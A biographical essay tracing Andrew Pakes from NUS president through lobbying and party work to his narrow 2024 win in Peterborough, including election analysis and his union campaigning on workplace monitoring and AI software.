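# Andrew Pakes: from student and union leadership to Labour MP for Peterborough

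## Student politics and early Labour work, 1996 to 2016

Andrew Pakes has been the Labour and Co-operative MP for Peterborough, a city in eastern England, since July 2024. Before that he was president of the National Union of Students, worked in communications and lobbying, and became a senior official of the trade union Prospect.

The National Union of Students (NUS) is a federation of university and college students' unions, which pay it an affiliation fee. Individual students belong to it only through their own union. According to Swain's *Is NUS serving the me generation?* (1999), when Pakes led the NUS it had around 720 member unions, represented about 3.5 million students and had a turnover of roughly £3.5 million. Delegates from the unions met each spring, usually in Blackpool, and elected the president.

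Labour Students, the Labour Party's student organisation, had held that presidency since 1982. Swain (1998) noted in *Left in power or left in the lurch?* that the organisation claimed 6,000 members and that the three most recent former presidents, all from Labour Students, had become MPs. The post was therefore a known route into Parliament as well as a union office, which Pakes's opponents stressed.

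Pakes stood under the "Labour and Co-operative" label in his later parliamentary contests, in Milton Keynes in 2010 and 2015 and in Peterborough in 2024. The Co-operative Party grew out of the movement of businesses owned by their customers or workers. Since 1927 it has had an agreement with Labour that the two parties do not run against each other. Some candidates belong to both parties and stand under the joint name, and those who win sit as Labour MPs.

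### The grants decision of 1996

Pakes joined the NUS national executive in 1996, after a politics degree and a master's in environmental management at the University of Hull. That spring the union dropped its long-standing demand that the state restore maintenance grants for students' living costs to their 1979 level and let students claim state benefits. Stuart Millar reported in *The Herald* on the day of the debate that the union itself estimated the demand would require an extra 5p on income tax.

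The Labour-dominated leadership had tried and failed to drop the policy at a special conference in Derby the year before. In Blackpool it made a more modest proposal, asking delegates to vote on three principles rather than a particular scheme: education free at the point of access, proper funding, and a student contribution linked to income. Douglas Trainer, the leadership's candidate for president, argued that as grants fell further below their 1979 level in real terms, the union moved further from the negotiating table. Clive Lewis, who stood against Trainer for the Campaign for Free Education (CFE), answered that education was a right and that the union should not accept any scheme that made students pay to learn. The CFE's supporters also suspected the leadership of trying to make it easier for Labour to propose a graduate tax.

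Swain (1998) recalled two years later, in *TV-struck president aims for political stage*, that Trainer and the new policy had both won. Neither account mentions Pakes, so his part in the decision is unknown, but he inherited the policy. Once the NUS had accepted that students would contribute to their living costs, it could not fight the end of the grant as wholeheartedly as it could fight tuition fees.

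The Labour government that took office in May 1997 replaced grants with loans and, from autumn 1998, charged new students a means-tested tuition fee of up to £1,000 a year, payable up front. The NUS attacked the plan partly on cost. The Independent reported union research that found collecting the fees would cost £15 million a year, almost double the government's figure.

### Two elections

Pakes became national treasurer in 1997 and also ran the union's environment campaign. Five people stood for president in spring 1998. Pakes was the favourite, as Labour Students candidates generally were. He promised to continue the campaign against fees but conceded that students should pay something towards living costs. His main rival, Kate Buckell, was president of the CFE and a member of the Marxist group Workers' Liberty. She wanted the government to tax the rich to pay for education, and she accused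 the NUS leadership of "cosying up to Blair".

Times Higher Education's *NUS leader-elect eyes higher loans* (1998) reported that Pakes won by 15 votes but gave no totals. *Save free education battle goes on* (May 2000), in the Socialist Party's monthly Socialist Today, put the left's presidential vote that year at 504 and called it an increase on 1998. That would mean Buckell had fewer than 504 votes and Pakes fewer than 519, although the union represented millions of students.

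The left also won the treasurer's post, by more than 100 votes. The winner, Tommy Hughes, supported a "can't pay, won't pay" policy on fees. When Pakes became president in the summer of 1998, Hughes, an opponent, took over his old job as treasurer.

A year later, *Far left set to win NUS* (Waugh, 1999) named Buckell as the favourite to beat Pakes and reported that officials at Millbank, then Labour's headquarters, had begun briefing against her. Pakes beat her by more than 120 votes, according to Times Higher Education's *NUS votes for Pakes to lead on* (1999), though the left won the treasurer's post again, this time narrowly, with Helen Aspell as its candidate.

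| Conference | Winner | Main opponent from the left | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 1998 | Andrew Pakes, Labour Students | Kate Buckell | 15 votes |
| March 1999 | Andrew Pakes, Labour Students | Kate Buckell | more than 120 votes |
| April 2000 | Owain James, independent | Alison Angus | 90 votes |

### What the two sides wanted

Both sides opposed tuition fees. They disagreed about the grant, and about whether students should refuse to pay.

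After his first win, Pakes told Times Higher Education that students would be willing to repay loans once they could afford to, if the loans gave them enough to take part in courses, sport and union affairs. He wanted larger loans, more money from government and industry, and no fees. "Our campaign is to scrap the legislation," he said, adding that his membership of Labour Students would not keep him quiet.

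On 12 November 1998, Pakes led a lobby of Parliament and delivered a Student Rights Charter to 10 Downing Street, calling for state-paid tuition, affordable housing and fair wages for part-time work. Students carried a mock cheque for £150 million to represent the first year's fees (Times Higher Education, *Students take to streets over fees*, 1998). The following week the CFE held its own march in London, which the NUS refused to support. A profile of Pakes in Times Higher Education hinted that this was because the CFE wanted to keep the grant, which NUS policy no longer supported. The reports don't cover the discussion that led to the refusal, so it is hard to tell whether Pakes drove the decision or went along with his executive.

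By March 1999 Pakes had expanded his argument. He wanted the union to stop arguing over grants versus loans, accept a mixed system, and press for help aimed at the poorest students: housing benefit, income support over the holidays and one-off allowances. He thought mass protest no longer suited students, because many were part-time, lived away from campus or had jobs, and hardship itself made campaigning difficult. Only one year-group was paying fees so far, and he hoped the campaign would "snowball" as more arrived. He also warned that several universities were already discussing top-up fees, which were extra charges above the national rate.

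Buckell, by contrast, said that students on the ground were much more radical than the people who dominated conference, and that they were acting without any lead from the union. Students had held sit-ins at University College London, Camberwell College of Arts and Goldsmiths College in the weeks before the vote, and the NUS had backed only the one at Goldsmiths. Buckell's manifesto called for direct action and non-payment. Charlotte Matthews, president of the students' union at Sheffield Hallam, argued that first-years who refused to pay were taking a real risk and could fairly expect their national union to support them. The conference nevertheless voted down motions for non-payment and for national demonstrations over the lost grants.

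Socialist Today made the clearest strategic case for non-payment a year later. It said that about £15 million had gone unpaid in the first year, and that the government might have had to retreat if the NUS had backed refusal with its money and authority. The unpaid sum would be a tenth of the £150 million on the students' mock cheque, but both figures come from campaigners, and the magazine accepted that some of it was owed by students who could not pay. It expected a much larger shortfall in the second year. In February 2000, just before the last instalment fell due, Times Higher Education's *Labour to dodge top NUS face-off* (2000) cited estimates of £3.5 million outstanding. The counts may not be comparable, but they give little sign of a growing boycott.

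Students who refused to pay the fee also risked suspension. Oxford suspended 14 in January 2000. By then the NUS position was to help people who could not afford the fee and to support direct action that students' unions had agreed constitutionally, but not to back "won't pay". This position seems defensible, since the NUS could not protect anyone from suspension, but it also suited a leadership whose party had introduced the fee.

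Neither strategy ended fees in England. Scotland abolished up-front fees in early 2000, after the Cubie report criticised them. In England the government proposed top-up fees in 2003, as SOAS Spirit's *25 Years Since the Introduction of Tuition Fees* recounts, so Pakes's 1999 warning proved justified.

### The Labour problem

Critics from several sides suspected the NUS leadership of working for the government. Thomson (1999) reported in *Youth wing call to cut the strings of labour \`puppets'* that Gavin Megaw, who chaired the Conservative Party's youth wing, said Labour Students were "controlled by Millbank". Owain James, Pakes's successor, later complained that the education secretary, David Blunkett, had thanked Labour Students for helping to bring in fees smoothly. Blunkett had thanked them during Trainer's presidency, and Trainer had also found it unhelpful. The evidence on Pakes himself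 is mixed. Union activists told Times Higher Education in 1998 that he seemed keener than some of his predecessors to keep his distance from the Labour leadership, perhaps because he had won so narrowly.

Pakes (1999) answered critics in a letter to *The Independent*, *No student revolt*, which listed five referendums in twelve months on whether to leave the NUS. The union had won them all with between 73 and 99 per cent of the vote, including 97 per cent at Southampton. By September Southampton's student leaders had decided to leave anyway, because they did not think the benefits justified the £64,000 annual fee. No campus-wide ballot had approved the move, and the NUS disputed it. The grievance there was more about value for money than about Labour. Pakes had already begun to respond to that kind of criticism by talking of better commercial services, more power for regional councils and,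 in his last months in office, individual membership.

In 2000 Labour Students put up no candidate for president, for the first time in 18 years. Pakes said that a Labour candidate would struggle midway through a Labour government's term, and that the effort was better spent on the coming general election. He also hoped the decision would reduce factional fighting. The left was unimpressed, since James was a Labour member and had Labour Students' support. Two years later, when Labour was trying to win the post back, Pakes called the contest "one of the dirtiest campaigns I've seen in NUS". Rudebeck's report *It's tough at the top* opens with that quotation.

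### Jobs and party posts, 2000 to 2016

There is less evidence about Pakes's career after the NUS. It consists mostly of diary items, staff lists and profiles on employers' websites. Firms write these profiles to impress clients and rarely include dates.

Pakes was due to become director of the New Times Network, a left-wing think tank, in 2000, but it is unclear whether he took the job. By spring 2002 he was press officer at the Association of University Teachers, a lecturers' union that later merged into the University and College Union. In May that year he stood for Labour in the Turkey Street ward of Enfield, in north London, as the diary column of Times Higher Education noted. He came last of six candidates for three seats, with 1,072 votes, on the day Labour lost control of the council. The column soon reported that he was leaving the union, probably in mid-2002, to become the Labour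 Party's head of political research. David Triesman, his former boss at the union, was by then the party's general secretary.

He also worked for Nicky Gavron, who was deputy mayor of London under Ken Livingstone from 2000 to 2003 and again from 2004 to 2008. Given where Pakes was in 2002, it seems more likely that he worked for her during the second period, but that is a guess. MayorWatch's *Gavron appointed Deputy Mayor* (2004) lists her duties as including planning and the mayor's environmental policies, among them a new climate change agency, so the work suited his degree. He was also a Southwark councillor from 2006 to 2010.

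In August 2010, three months after his first defeat in Milton Keynes, Pakes had a profile on the website of Connect Public Affairs, a lobbying firm. It is not known when he joined or left. The profile also appears to be the source for his time as chair of SERA, the Socialist Environment and Resources Association, which would mean he became chair in 2010 or earlier. SERA is one of Labour's socialist societies, membership groups that affiliate to the party and have a say in its policy. *Make Britain a Clean Energy Superpower* (2026), published by SERA, describes it as the party's environmental affiliate. Pakes was still active there in autumn 2015, when he and Melanie Smallman, then co-chair, wrote an opinion piece on climate leadership for SERA's *New Ground* (2015). He also represented the socialist societies on the National Policy Forum, through which Labour consults its members, unions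 and affiliates on its programme, but the years he did so are uncertain.

Pakes worked for Mary Creagh in Labour's shadow Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) team. Creagh was shadow environment secretary from October 2010 to October 2013, so he must have done this work during those three years. He cannot have been a "special adviser" in the British government sense, a temporary civil servant whom a minister appoints to give political advice, because Labour was in opposition and Creagh was not a minister. Biographies still give him that title, which goes back to the website of a later employer, Tetra Strategy.

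The loose usage was not unique to him. The Mayor of London's staff biography *Dr Nick Bowes* gives the same title to an aide who worked for Sadiq Khan between 2010 and 2015, when Khan was shadow justice secretary. The author note to Dyster (2024), in *People first*, uses the more accurate term "political adviser" for someone who did the equivalent job for a later shadow environment secretary.

Pakes became director and head of public affairs at Tetra Strategy, another lobbying firm. Powerbase's *Tetra Strategy*, an entry in a wiki run by campaigners against corporate lobbying, reproduces the firm's staff registers. Pakes is absent from those for late 2012 and the first half of 2013 but appears in the one for September to November 2014. He probably joined after Creagh left the Defra brief, and he was there in the months before his second Milton Keynes candidacy. Tetra's clients that autumn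 included the engineering company AMEC, Toyota Motor Europe, BSW Timber and the Lotteries Council. The registers do not match clients to individual lobbyists, so they do not show which accounts Pakes handled. Tetra's team page still carried his profile in November 2016, but such pages are often out of date.

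## Five elections: Southwark, Milton Keynes and Peterborough

Pakes kept standing for office while he worked in communications and lobbying. After coming last in Enfield in 2002, he won a council seat in Southwark in 2006 and then lost two general elections in Milton Keynes. In 2022 Labour members in Peterborough chose him as their candidate, and in 2024 he won the seat by 118 votes.

### Livesey ward, 2006

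Southwark, an inner London borough, elects its whole council every four years. Each ward had three seats in 2006, and each voter could choose up to three candidates. In Livesey, Labour took all three seats from the Liberal Democrats. Mary Foulkes won 1,831 votes, Richard Livingstone 1,797 and Pakes 1,698. Pakes was chosen by 45.9% of those who voted and finished 185 votes ahead of the best-placed Liberal Democrat.

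Labour lost 182 councillors across London that day. In Southwark it gained five seats, most of them in Livesey, and lost five. The three Labour candidates in Livesey finished within 133 votes of one another, which suggests that people were mostly voting for the party. Labour and the Liberal Democrats ended with 28 seats each, and no party had a majority on the council.

### Two defeats in Milton Keynes

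Pakes served in Southwark until May 2010 and gave up the seat to stand for Parliament in Milton Keynes North. He had grown up in Newport Pagnell, a town in the constituency. His main opponent, the Conservative Mark Lancaster, was already MP for the predecessor seat, North East Milton Keynes. Otto (2010), in *Milton Keynes North sees another Tory target seat win*, mistakenly called Pakes the incumbent but noted that the seat was number 14 on the Conservative target list.

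It ranked so high because boundary changes had made it very close. Estimates of how the new constituency would have voted in 2005 put Labour 1.7 points ahead, so Labour would lose it on a swing of less than one point. Swing is the average of one party's gain and another's loss in vote share, in percentage points.

UK Parliament's *General election for the constituency of Milton Keynes North on 6 May* gives Lancaster 23,419 votes (43.5%) and Pakes 14,458 (26.8%), a majority of 8,961. The Conservative share rose by 7.3 points and Labour's fell by 11.1. These changes average to a swing of 9.2 points, which matches the figure in biographies of Pakes but depends on the 2005 estimate. Biographies also call it one of the largest Labour-to-Conservative swings in the country that year. It was certainly well above average, but confirming that claim would require ranking the swings in every seat.

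Labour lost 90 seats nationally in 2010, and its 29.0% of the vote was its lowest share since 1983. The Conservatives won the most seats but no majority. *General election 2010* (Thompson, 2010) put the national swing from Labour to the Conservatives at 4.9 points. Labour would have lost Milton Keynes North by a clear margin on a swing of that size, so Pakes would have needed an exceptional result to win, but he did much worse than average.

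Part of the difference was probably local. UK Parliament's *General election for the constituency of Milton Keynes South on 6 May* shows a swing to the Conservatives of about 6 points in the neighbouring seat, where Labour had a different candidate. That leaves about 3 points to explain in Milton Keynes North. Some of that may be due to Lancaster's advantage as a sitting MP, and some to Pakes's appeal, or lack of it.

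Pakes moved to Milton Keynes South for the next general election. Iain Stewart, the Conservative who had won the seat in 2010, beat him by 27,601 votes to 18,929, according to UK Parliament's *General election for the constituency of Milton Keynes South on 7 May*. Stewart's majority of 8,672 was almost 3,500 larger than in 2010. Pakes's 32.1% was almost the same as Labour's share in 2010, but the Conservative share rose by 5.2 points, a swing of about 2.7 points.

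The national result does not explain this one. The Conservatives won a majority in 2015, with 330 seats to Labour's 232 (House of Commons Library, 2015). But Labour's share of the vote rose from 29.0% to 30.4%, while the Conservatives' rose from 36.1% to 36.8%, a swing to Labour of about a third of a point (tutor2u, *2015 General Election Results Summary*). UK Parliament's *General election for the constituency of Milton Keynes North on 7 May* shows that in Milton Keynes North, the seat Pakes had left, Labour's share rose by 3.5 points under its new candidate, Emily Darlington, with almost no swing either way.

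Pakes had the worse swing of the two Milton Keynes seats both times. Over the two elections combined, though, each seat swung to the Conservatives by about 9 points, with the North swinging more in the first and the South more in the second. Perhaps both seats were heading the same way and Pakes happened to stand in the wrong one each time. Or perhaps he lost Labour a few points in each, and the party won some back in the North once he had gone. The results fit either explanation, but a few points would not have won Labour either seat.

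### The Peterborough selection, 2022

Members of the local Labour Party voted to make Pakes the candidate for Peterborough. LabourList's *Our rundown of Labour parliamentary selections over the weekend* (2022) reported his win in late July. It named no other contenders and gave no voting figures for Peterborough, though it did for some other seats. It is unknown who else stood, if anyone did, or how close the result was.

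Labour had allowed 35 local parties to select their candidates early, according to LabourList's *Three more Labour parliamentary candidates selected over the weekend* (2022), and Peterborough was probably one of them. The early start gave Pakes almost two years to campaign. He was then director of communications and research at Prospect, and had become its deputy general secretary by the time of the campaign. After the vote he wrote on Twitter that the Conservatives were "selling Peterborough short".

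The seat had changed hands often enough to be worth an early start. In 2019 voters removed their MP, Fiona Onasanya, through a recall petition. She had won the seat for Labour but was sitting as an independent after the party expelled her over a criminal conviction. Lisa Forbes won the June by-election for Labour with only 30.9% of the vote, LabourList reported. At the general election six months later, the Conservative Paul Bristow beat Forbes by 46.7% to 41.3%.

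### The campaign and the count, 2024

As a candidate, Pakes wrote about food policy for the Social Market Foundation, a think tank. He argued that the cost of living crisis and the supply shocks since the war in Ukraine had made food a serious political issue, and that the country needed a new food plan to secure supplies and help the economy grow. He knew the subject from his work for Labour's shadow Defra team.

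When the BBC asked its audience what mattered to them for a candidates' debate, local voters also asked about immigration, net zero, access to dentists and investment in the city centre, according to BBC News' *Election 2024* (2024). Pakes and Bristow took part with the Reform UK, Green and Liberal Democrat candidates. Amjad Hussain of the Workers Party of Britain, a left-wing party led by George Galloway, was not in the line-up but went on to win 12.1% of the vote.

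The Conservatives had already lost half their council seats in the city council elections in May. Labour gained five seats, even though its share of the vote fell by about 6 points.

Officials expected to declare the parliamentary result at around 2am on 5 July. At 3.32am, just after Bristow reached the count, they announced a full recount, which BBC News understood he had requested. Peterborough City Council's *General Election results announced* confirms that there was a recount, and that there was another for North West Cambridgeshire, the constituency covering the southern part of the city. The Peterborough result came at 4.55am. UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Peterborough on 4 July 2024* gives the full figures:

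| Candidate | Party | Votes | Share | Change in points, from estimated 2019 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Pakes | Labour and Co-operative | 13,418 | 32.0% | −9.5 |
| Paul Bristow | Conservative | 13,300 | 31.8% | −14.7 |
| Sue Morris | Reform UK | 5,379 | 12.8% | +8.4 |
| Amjad Hussain | Workers Party of Britain | 5,051 | 12.1% | new |
| Nicola Day | Green | 2,542 | 6.1% | +4.6 |
| Nick Sandford | Liberal Democrat | 1,746 | 4.2% | −0.7 |
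| Tom Rogers | Christian Peoples Alliance | 225 | 0.5% | +0.2 |
| Zahid Khan | Independent | 211 | 0.5% | new |

Pakes's majority was 118 votes, or 0.28% of the 41,872 valid votes. Some biographies give 0.2%, probably because they subtract one rounded share from the other. Bristow would have won if 60 of Pakes's voters had switched to him. Officials rejected 143 ballot papers, more than the majority. The House of Commons Library's *A large rise in marginal seats* ranks Peterborough as the tenth closest contest in the country. North West Cambridgeshire, which Labour's Sam Carling won by 39 votes, came fourth.

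Pakes said it was "the privilege" of his life to represent the city and called Bristow a strong contender (BBC News' *Labour wins Peterborough and NW Cambridgeshire*). Bristow blamed "real mistakes nationally" but also told supporters, "Locally – this was my loss" (CambsNews' *Labour win Peterborough and NW Cambs but it was close run*, 2024).

### How Labour gained the seat on a smaller share

The parliamentary candidate with the most votes wins, however small their share. The Conservatives started 5 points ahead of Labour, 46.5% to 41.5%, on the estimated 2019 figures for the new boundaries. Labour's share then fell by 9.5 points and the Conservatives' by 14.7. The 5.2-point difference between those losses was just enough to overturn the Conservative lead. The swing to Labour is half that difference, 2.6 points.

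Both parties' vote shares fell, but Labour's fell less. The swing therefore doesn't mean that voters simply moved from the Conservatives to Labour, though some surely did. The boundary changes made little difference to the calculation, since the estimated 2019 shares are within 0.2 points of the actual shares in the old constituency.

Reform, the Workers Party and the Greens together gained about 25 points, roughly what the two largest parties lost. Kate Moser Andon, the BBC's political reporter for Cambridgeshire, wrote that Reform had split would-be Conservative voters, and called the Workers Party a potential threat to Labour. This natural reading suggests that the result depended on which main party lost more of its supporters to a rival. If Reform had not stood, Bristow would have needed a net gain over Pakes of only 119 votes from Reform's 5,379 voters, about 2%, to hold the seat. Pakes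 might well have won comfortably if the Workers Party had not stood.

But these are guesses about what people would have done. The official figures are totals for each candidate, and they don't record how anyone voted in 2019 or what they cared about in 2024. Some former Labour voters may have gone to Reform, and others may have stayed at home. With a majority of 118, Pakes's long campaign, the debate or his views on food could each have been decisive, but the totals don't show whether any of them won him votes.

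Labour won 411 of the 650 Commons seats that night with 33.7% of the vote, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *How many votes did Labour get in 2024?* (2025). BBC News' *Election 2024* shows Labour's national share up 1.6 points and the Conservatives' down 19.9, a swing of about 10.8 points. Peterborough's swing was a quarter of that, so Bristow's remark that he had done far better than other Conservatives was fair.

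Labour's falling share was not unusual. More in Common, a polling and research organisation, found that the party's vote fell across the seats it already held, and that almost all its increases came in seats it gained. Labour gained Peterborough, but its vote fell there too. In North West Cambridgeshire, which covers the south of the city, the swing was over 20 points. The two seats are hard to compare because Labour had only 22.2% in the southern one in 2019, so it had much less to lose, and the BBC's results list no Workers Party candidate there.

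| Contest | Pakes's votes | Pakes's share | Result | Local swing | National swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milton Keynes North, 2010 | 14,458 | 26.8% | Lost by 8,961 | 9.2 to Conservatives | 4.9 to Conservatives |
| Milton Keynes South, 2015 | 18,929 | 32.1% | Lost by 8,672 | 2.7 to Conservatives | about 0.3 to Labour |
| Peterborough, 2024 | 13,418 | 32.0% | Won by 118 | 2.6 to Labour | 10.8 to Labour |

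UK Parliament's *Andrew Pakes Elections contested* lists the three results. Pakes won Peterborough with 5,511 fewer votes than he had received when he lost in Milton Keynes South. His share of the vote was almost identical in both, but the Conservative share was 46.8% in Milton Keynes South and 31.8% in Peterborough.

Labour's swing was worse than the national one in all three contests. Pakes faced a sitting Conservative MP each time, and sitting MPs often have some personal support, but this is unlikely to explain the 8-point gap in Peterborough, where the Workers Party's 12.1% is a likelier reason. His win depended on a collapse in the Conservative vote that had little to do with him, and it left him almost no room for a fall in Labour's support. In the city council elections of May 2026, Labour won two of the 18 seats up for election.

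## At Prospect: communications, research and technology at work

Before he won Peterborough, Pakes spent several years as an official of Prospect, a trade union for engineers, scientists, managers and other specialists. Prospect had over 155,000 members according to his speaker biography for the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills Conference 2023* (2023), and now has 163,000 according to the TUC (Trades Union Congress), the federation to which most large British unions belong. Members include nuclear engineers and frontline staff who often work alone outdoors, and the union's Bectu section covers film, television and theatre.

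Pakes's main subject there was the software that employers use to monitor and manage their staff. He wanted employers to consult workers, through their union, before introducing it.

### Posts at the union and outside it

Tetra Strategy's team page still listed Pakes in November 2016, and he was Prospect's research director by March 2021. He probably joined the union between those dates. Biographies also call him head of communications, organising and external affairs, which may have been an earlier post.

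The date of his promotion is also uncertain. The witness list for the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's *Post-pandemic economic growth* inquiry lists him as deputy general secretary and research director on 15 November 2022. Six months later, Hansard's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill* (2023) still listed him as director of communications and research, but Pakes introduced himself as "one of the deputy general secretaries". He evidently held both posts at once, so he may already have been a deputy when Peterborough's Labour members chose him as their candidate in July 2022. He was still a deputy during his candidacy and probably left when he entered Parliament in July 2024.

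The union probably appointed Pakes rather than holding an election. Prospect (2012) announced that its national executive committee had confirmed the appointments of a new deputy general secretary and a new director of communications and research. The union may have changed its practice over the next decade, but there is no sign that Pakes faced a ballot.

His union work led to roles elsewhere. He represented trade unions on the AI expert panel of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on economic policy, and sat on the TUC's AI working group. It is unclear what he personally contributed to either. TechTarget's author profile, *Andrew Pakes*, lists a visiting fellowship at the Digital Futures at Work Research Centre.

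He was also a trustee of the National Energy Foundation, a charity based in Milton Keynes, from June 2017 to April 2018, and of the LGBT rights charity Stonewall from 2019 to 2022. The Stonewall dates come from his online profile. He sat on the board of CDS Co-operatives, which provides social and co-operative housing in London and the south-east, but the dates are uncertain.

### Consultation before the software arrives

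Pakes based his main proposal on existing law. Under the UK's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that plans to use personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk must first carry out a data protection impact assessment. It has to set out what it will do with the data, what harm could follow and how it will reduce that harm. It should also seek the views of the people affected or their representatives, which gave unions a way to take part in the assessment.

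If an employer wants to buy software that allocates tasks, the assessment gives the union a reason to ask what data the product records, where the supplier stores it and whether managers will use it in appraisals. The union can then press for limits. Pakes also valued the duty to review assessments, because suppliers add features long after the employer has bought the product.

Prospect wrote guidance on these assessments and trained its workplace representatives to use them. Mary Towers, the TUC's policy officer for employment rights, praised that work when she and Pakes gave evidence to MPs on 10 May 2023, but she said that employers had very little awareness of the obligation. Pakes overstated the obligation when he told the committee that employers must consult workers or their representatives. The regulation says they should seek those views "where appropriate".

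The hearing was about a data protection bill from the Conservative government. Alexandra Sinclair of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told the same committee that the bill would require organisations to explain little more than why they use data. Pakes said this could "open the back door" to "dodgy surveillance". He argued that few British companies develop their own AI and that most buy products designed for American or Chinese workplaces. Prospect had taken part in a project that tracked more than 500 surveillance products on the international market. Without a proper assessment, an employer might not know where such a product sent its data.

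Paul Bristow, the Conservative MP whom Pakes beat 14 months later, was a member of the committee and attended that afternoon's sitting but did not question Pakes. Another Conservative, Mark Eastwood, declared his membership of Prospect before asking how common monitoring was.

Chi Onwurah, a Labour member, asked whether workers could freely consent to sharing their data. Pakes thought the standard for consent should be higher at work than in a shop. A customer can choose whether to give a retailer an email address, but an employee depends on the employer for a living. He therefore wanted employers to say what data they collected and then negotiate over its use.

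Prospect's own policy in *AI and tech at work* goes further, demanding that workers agree to any collection of data about them and own the results. The consent requirement is in tension with what Pakes told Onwurah. If individual consent means little when one side has most of the power, a rule that depends on each worker's agreement may not protect workers much. Collective rights avoid this problem, and Prospect's *Future of work, technology and data* lists them among the union's aims. As an example, Towers told MPs that if workers had the same right to their data as their employer, they could pool it and look for pay gaps between men and women.

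Scholars have questioned how much unions can achieve this way. Dencik et al. (2024), in *What do data rights do for workers*, interviewed 15 UK unions and asked how data rights relate to employment law and to wider efforts to improve working lives. They chose Britain partly because it has relatively weak labour regulation and tough restrictions on unions. A weakness of Pakes's approach is that an employer can listen to a union's views on an assessment and then carry on as planned. Unions need either bargaining power or a stronger law to turn consultation into negotiation.

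### Monitoring

Pakes did not want to ban monitoring. His best example was satellite tracking of people who work alone in risky places. If they stop answering the radio, everyone has an interest in knowing where they are. In negotiations with employers, Prospect had accepted tracking for that purpose but objected to its use in performance reviews. Pakes did not want managers using it to tell people that they drove too slowly between jobs, or to question them about long lunches in the same café.

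At the business committee's hearing in November 2022, he had described what happens without such an agreement. Computer Weekly's *AI adopted without due consideration for workers, MPs told* reported his account of Microsoft's office software, which gained a "productivity score" after many employers had bought it for ordinary purposes. Months later, he said, members were called into disciplinary meetings where managers cited their email traffic and the websites they had visited. He called this "the creepier use of this technology" but blamed management practice rather than the software. In 2023 he acknowledged that Microsoft had "rowed back" on the score.

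These are a union official's accounts of members' cases, without the employers' side. They make it plausible that managers used the data this way but don't show how often, and Pakes relied on surveys for that.

| Date | Source | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Pakes | Companies monitoring workers or planning to | One in five |
| November 2022 | Pakes | British workers subject to surveillance software | One in five |
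| May 2023 | Pakes | Prospect members reporting digital monitoring or tracking | About a third |
| May 2023 | Towers, for the TUC | Workers who thought some monitoring took place at their workplace | About 60% |

The first figure comes from Prospect's *Workers must be consulted on the use of AI* (2021). The Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee attributed the second to Prospect's survey work and "wider polling". Pakes's figures lack sample sizes and question wording, which makes them hard to assess. The rise from a fifth to a third also cannot show that monitoring grew, because one figure covers British workers and the other covers Prospect's members, who are mostly professionals and specialists.

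A union can poll its members to learn what monitoring they have noticed and what worries them, which helps it decide what to negotiate about. It would need a sample of the whole workforce to estimate how common monitoring is across the economy, and even then the poll would measure how many workers are aware of being monitored. Pakes said that working people did not know what data their employers collected. If he was right, surveys of workers will miss some monitoring.

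Laurence Turner of the GMB, a general union, gave the business committee a better-documented survey, with 1,500 responses from a randomised sample of GMB members. In it, 32% of respondents said surveillance at work was harming their mental health and wellbeing. Among respondents who knew that algorithms were managing their work, the figure was close to 50%. That is worrying, but it does not prove that the algorithms caused the harm, because people who are already unhappy at work may be more likely to notice how their employer watches them.

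### Software that hires, ranks and dismisses

Pakes treated monitoring and automated management as one problem, because automated management uses the data that monitoring collects. He told the business committee about software that gives a worker a set time for each task. Workers could not tell whether managers then used the data to speed up the job or to decide who was a "good" or "bad" worker. He said health and safety law dealt with physical harm and had no adequate language for harm done with data.

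In 2023 Pakes proposed that any system that could affect a worker's standing, contract or relationship of trust with the employer should count as high risk and receive the strictest treatment. This would include software that helped decide on hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. An employer would have to assess such a system and consult staff before using it, and a person would have to remain accountable for the decisions.

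This test is broad enough that, read literally, it could cover an ordinary staff rota if managers used the rota to decide who was reliable. But it would have settled what "high-risk" meant, which the bill left open. The Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, had told the same committee that morning that the term's meaning was unclear.

Pakes also made a practical case for union voice, arguing that the people who do a job often understand its problems better than the company selling the software. He pointed to competitor countries where both automation and worker participation were higher than in Britain, and to Britain's own nuclear and motor industries. The international comparison is suggestive, but those countries differ from Britain in many other ways that could explain their productivity.

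### The employers' and the government's case

Brian Palmer of Amazon, who gave evidence alongside Pakes in November 2022, said that automation in the company's warehouses reduced repetitive injuries and that its systems tracked goods rather than people. Darren Jones, the committee's chair, replied that a 63-year-old constituent had two strikes for packing too slowly and could lose the job at a third. Palmer then accepted that Amazon could dismiss workers for missing productivity targets, though with a person involved in the decision. Amazon later wrote that part of his evidence had not been fully correct.

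Neil Ross of techUK, a trade association for technology firms, cited research by Deloitte that AI could raise UK labour productivity by 25% by 2035. Ross was more worried about slow adoption than about misuse, because only 15% of small companies had adopted at least one AI technology, compared with 68% of large ones. Tania Bowers of the Association of Professional Staffing Companies said automation made hiring faster. The association added that most screening used simple algorithms with human oversight.

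Sian McKinley, an employment lawyer at Herbert Smith Freehills, made a more careful case for monitoring in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights at work* (2023). Employers scan email to stop data breaches and phishing, record calls because financial rules require it, and track drivers' hours to keep them safe and within the law. McKinley thought monitoring had to be proportionate, and that more invasive monitoring needed a stronger justification. That is close to Pakes's view of satellite tracking. If they disagreed, it was about who should judge proportionality. Under existing law the employer judges first and a regulator or court may review the decision later, while Pakes wanted the union involved from the start.

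The Conservative government preferred to rely on existing regulators. Its white paper of March 2023 set out five principles, including fairness and transparency, which regulators would apply in their own fields without a new law. Ministers said they did not want to hold organisations back from using AI. At the May hearing the data minister, John Whittingdale, asked Pakes whether the bill would benefit Prospect's members through growth and jobs "if we get this right". Pakes agreed with the aim but said those words were "doing a lot of heavy lifting".

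One advantage of relying on regulators is that they know their sectors and can adjust guidance faster than Parliament can amend a law. But this helps workers only if a regulator is responsible for the workplace and has the staff to act. Carly Kind of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the business committee that Britain had more than 100 regulators and that workers would feel the gaps between them first. The director of labour market enforcement wrote that the three bodies enforcing employment rules were already stretched and had little expertise in AI.

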